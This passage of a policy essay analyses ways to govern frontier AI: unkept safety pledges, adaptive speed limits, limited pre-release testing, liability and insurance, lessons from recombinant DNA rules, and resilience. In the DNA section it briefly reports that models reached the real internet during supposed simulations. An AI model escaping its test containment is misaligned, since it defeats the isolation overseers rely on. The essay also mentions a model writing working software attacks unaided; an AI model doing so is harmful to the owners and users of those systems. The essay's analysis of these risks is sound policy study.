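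A promise to publish something is easier to check. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight had not done so about 18 months later, including all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* similarly describes companies setting aside commitments that conflict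 with releasing a model. Both organisations want more outside scrutiny of AI companies, but anyone can check many of these changes by comparing the companies' public documents.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a durable replacement. This is strong evidence against relying on pledges alone, but weaker evidence against the agreements that Han and colleagues propose, because those include penalties, which they consider essential. Nobody has tried such an agreement among the leading AI companies, and firms that signed pledges without penalties might refuse to sign an agreement that has them.

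In their newer proposals, the companies resemble the model's conditional signers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, so one important refusal would prevent the pause.

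### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A regulator that does not trust developers to sort themselves can set a limit and revise it as evidence arrives. Some evidence comes from learning by doing, which means developing the technology further or using it more widely. For example, a hospital might try a diagnostic system on more patients and find a group for whom it fails. Other evidence comes from learning by waiting, because some effects, such as a slow side effect among the first patients, appear only with time, even if use stays the same. Learning by doing can spread harm before anyone discovers it, and learning by waiting postpones the technology's benefits.

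*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by waiting, which Acemoglu and Lensman studied, and learning by doing, which Gans studied. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and it cannot scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, perhaps much more, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

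In one analysis, an adaptive speed limit protects society best in the worst case, whatever the firm may have learned privately and however keen it is to scale up the technology. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. It forbids the firm to go further, charges the firm nothing below that limit, and revises the limit as it learns.

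The proof depends on how much a regulator can infer when a firm that is keen to proceed holds back. Suppose a product brings society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and does 100 of harm if it isn't, and the firm would gain the full benefit but bear only 20 of the harm. For a single decision, society wants to go ahead if the chance that the product is safe exceeds 50%, whereas the firm wants to go ahead above about 17%. If the firm stops below the limit, it must think the product is unlikely to be safe, so society would want it to stop too. But if the firm wants to continue, it may think the product is 95% likely to be safe or only 20%. The regulator can therefore leave the decision to stop to the firm, but not the decision to continue.

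No rule can guarantee more, because in the worst case the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The best the regulator could do then is run the technology itself.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. For example, a regulator that paid firms to reach the limit would later regret it, because a firm with bad news would stop sooner without the payment.

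The guarantee fails if the firm is more cautious than society. Suppose the maker of a diagnostic system would earn only 20 of the 100 if it worked, because most of the benefit goes to patients, but would have to pay for all the harm. It would go ahead only if it were at least 83% sure of success. It would abandon systems that society would want, and a speed limit could not prevent this.

The model also has only one firm. In a race, a developer with worrying test results may continue up to the limit because it fears losing the prize. The limit would still stop it there, but the regulator could no longer count on the firm to choose to stop earlier.

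To calculate the limit, the regulator needs its own estimates of how likely and how serious the harm is at each scale, and of what further use or delay would reveal. It must also be able to measure how far a firm has scaled up. The regulator therefore still has to forecast, although it doesn't need to know what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

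Time can also allow people to build safeguards. When Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become safe over time in their model, a speed limit remains the best rule. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI models is a simple speed limit, but its length is fixed. To match the theorem, it would have to grow or shrink with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up taught people a great deal.

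### A fixed fee and a hard limit

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), studies a firm that learns only by doing and a regulator that at first learns nothing. In that setting, the rule with the best guarantee charges a fixed fee to begin risky research, adds no further charge up to a hard limit, and bans research beyond that limit. The limit protects society. The fee is there to raise revenue, which the 2024 paper counts as a gain to the regulator and the 2026 paper does not.

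An alternative is to tax each additional unit of research. Its weakness is clearest when the harm is rare and extreme, like a pandemic from an engineered virus. Each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident that its research is safe, and in the worst case its confidence grows just enough to make another month worth the tax. Someone who bore all the harm from a disaster would have stopped long before. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society's loss under such a tax may be unbounded, while a hard limit stops the firm however confident it has become.

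If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the limit, but only in response to what it has learned itself. It should not raise the limit just because a firm has grown more enthusiastic. The regulator therefore has a strong reason to employ its own experts, since it can never safely relax the limit if it learns nothing.

To set the fee, the regulator needs some idea of what the research is worth to the firm, because the fee is the most that the firm would pay if it expected to learn nothing along the way. Like other fixed costs, the fee would also favour large firms, a problem that cannot arise in a model with one firm. A regulator that cares about safety and not revenue could drop the fee and keep the limit.

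### Limited release before wide use

A limit on users can contain the damage from a new system while the first users provide evidence about its dangers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator and a more optimistic developer who disagree about how dangerous a new system is. Nobody else can observe what the developer really believes.

In one model, a tax based on the harm that occurs fails because optimistic developers do not expect to pay it. A tax set in advance could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But pessimists would pay less, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

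In the two-stage solution, the regulator allows a full release at once if the expected benefit to users exceeds the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it permits a test on a limited number of users and uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Within the model, this achieves the best possible outcome without the regulator having to find out what the developer believes.

The best size for the test balances what it reveals against the harm it does. For example, a test with 100,000 users might be certain to reveal whether a system is harmful, while one with 25,000 would have a 50% chance. If the paper's formula gives 25,000 as the best number and the expected net harm from each tester's use then doubles, the best number falls to 6,250, and the regulator accepts a 25% chance of learning the answer. A developer left to itself would choose a larger test, since it ignores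 much of the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the work, people found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks. In April 2026, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos before wider use, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for them without human guidance.

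Later events show why the model includes a disagreement between developer and regulator. In June, Anthropic released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The government disagreed with Anthropic's judgment that the product was ready, and there was no agreed test to settle the matter beforehand. Project Glasswing shows that a limited release is feasible for a frontier model, but because it was voluntary, it does not show that every developer would choose one.

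Compulsory approval would also change the race. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine developer cannot collect its prize until the authorities accept its evidence of safety, while the winner of an AI race can usually release its product without approval. If approval depended on a limited test, a developer that finished first by skipping precautions could still lose the prize.

The rule works only if a release can be undone. In the model, when a release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow or forbid the system at the start. A test therefore cannot begin with a downloadable AI model, although developers who want to publish one could first offer it through their own servers. Even then, a small test may miss harms that appear only with wide use, such as political polarisation, or that take years to develop. The regulator has to know whether the harm it fears would show up in a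 test of that size and length.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability requires the least foresight from a regulator. A developer pays for the harm its product does, so it has a reason to find out about the risk and take precautions. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this leads to the best outcome for society if the developer and society agree about the risks and the developer can pay for all the damage.

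Liability works badly if the harm is too large for the company to pay for. Imagine a company worth $1 billion whose product has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A $50 million precaution would remove the danger and spare society $1 billion of expected harm. But the company can lose no more than the $1 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend the $50 million.

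Compulsory insurance can help even if it covers only part of the damage. With $10 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $100 million if the company were careless and nothing if it took the precaution. If the premium reflected that difference, the precaution would pay for itself. Because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, it may also correct a developer's excessive optimism. But $90 billion of damage would remain uninsured, so most victims of a disaster would still receive nothing.

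Neither measure works for harm that nobody can trace. If victims can prove who harmed them in only one case out of ten, the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the damage. A court could multiply the damages by ten, but only up to what the developer could pay. Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that never leads to a claim.

| Situation | Liability | Compulsory insurance |
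|---|---|---|
| Developer is too optimistic | Weak incentive to be careful | Helps if the insurer judges the risk better |
| Harm exceeds the developer's assets | Weak incentive and unpaid victims | Helps up to the insured amount |
| Nobody can trace the harm | Fails | Fails |

A court needs only evidence of what happened and who caused it, but an insurer has to make a forecast. Compulsory insurance therefore moves the forecast from the regulator to a company with money at stake, which may still lack the evidence to make a good one. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. If insurance were compulsory and no company offered it, the rule would amount to a ban, and insurers rather than legislators would decide which AI races could continue.

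### How the rules on recombinant DNA loosened

Biologists have already worked under strict early rules that were later relaxed. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

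They agreed to match precautions to suspected risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding, but they did not bind private companies.

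The first ranking of experiments was largely guesswork, so researchers tested it. In 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a high-containment laboratory, NIH scientists also put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, then exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt.

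Strict early rules did have drawbacks. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team took its work to a high-containment laboratory in Britain because the guidelines restricted experiments with natural human genes. Scientists working with the company Genentech used chemically made DNA, and the lighter rules for it helped them win the race in 1978.

The guidelines could be loosened safely because researchers could test the feared harm directly, in a sealed room, at modest cost. Some AI dangers can be tested in a similar way, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. But isolation is harder to guarantee, as Anthropic found when its models reached the real internet during supposed simulations. Researchers can't test other questions in a laboratory, such as how millions of people would respond to AI persuasion. A regulator that starts with strict rules and plans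 to relax them therefore needs a rough ranking of the dangers and a test that could prove the ranking wrong.

It also needs staff who can read the results. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build this capacity before they decide what to regulate. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protections, testing of new models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible, which is plausible for reporting but less so for compulsory tests that delay a release. Governments would not have to predict the harm now, but officials would later have to recognise when the evidence justified using their powers.

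### Resilience

Society can also prepare to withstand harm from AI, whichever race produces it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They accept that AI could transform society, but think it will do so only as fast as people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, controlling the models cannot be the only defence, because someone will always have a model that the controls don't cover.

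A hospital that can still treat patients when its diagnostic system fails is protected against a careless American developer, a foreign one outside the regulator's reach and a criminal who tampers with the software, without having to predict which it will face. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that organisations running American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. Many of them may therefore lack such a fallback.

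Resilience matters more when a regulator forecasts badly. Suppose that better preparation would halve the harm H from each of the 10 harmful races in the earlier screening example. Preparation would prevent 5H of harm with no rule in place, 2H if a targeted rule had already stopped 6 of the harmful races, and 1H if a more accurate rule had stopped 8. A government with little confidence in its choice of races should therefore spend more on preparation.

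Preparing for failures does not remove a developer's incentive to skip precautions, and could strengthen it. If public money pays for the backup systems, a careless developer has less to fear from lawsuits and angry customers when its product fails. Preparation also does little against a disaster that nobody survives, or one that spreads faster than people can respond. And it requires local knowledge. A power company can prepare for the failure of the model that balances its grid without knowing how the race to build the next one will end, but it has to know which of its operations depend on that model and how to run them without it.
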